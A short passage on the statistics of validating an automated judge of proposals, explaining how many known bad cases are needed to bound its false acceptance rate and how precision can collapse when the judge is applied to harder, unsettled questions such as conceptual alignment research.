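Measuring a very low false acceptance rate takes many cases whose correct answers are already known. A judge that rejects 100 out of 100 bad candidates could still have a false acceptance rate as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. It would have to reject about 3,000 bad candidates without a mistake to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

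The bigger problem is that settled cases may be easier than open ones, which could be why people have settled them. Suppose one proposal in ten is good and a judge accepts 90% of the good ones. If it wrongly accepts 2% of bad proposals on settled cases, it might accept 20% on open questions. The share of accepted proposals that are good would then fall from 83% to 33%, but the verdicts would look just as confident. This problem is worst for conceptual proposals, because few of them have been settled and alignment researchers still disagree about which ones were progress.
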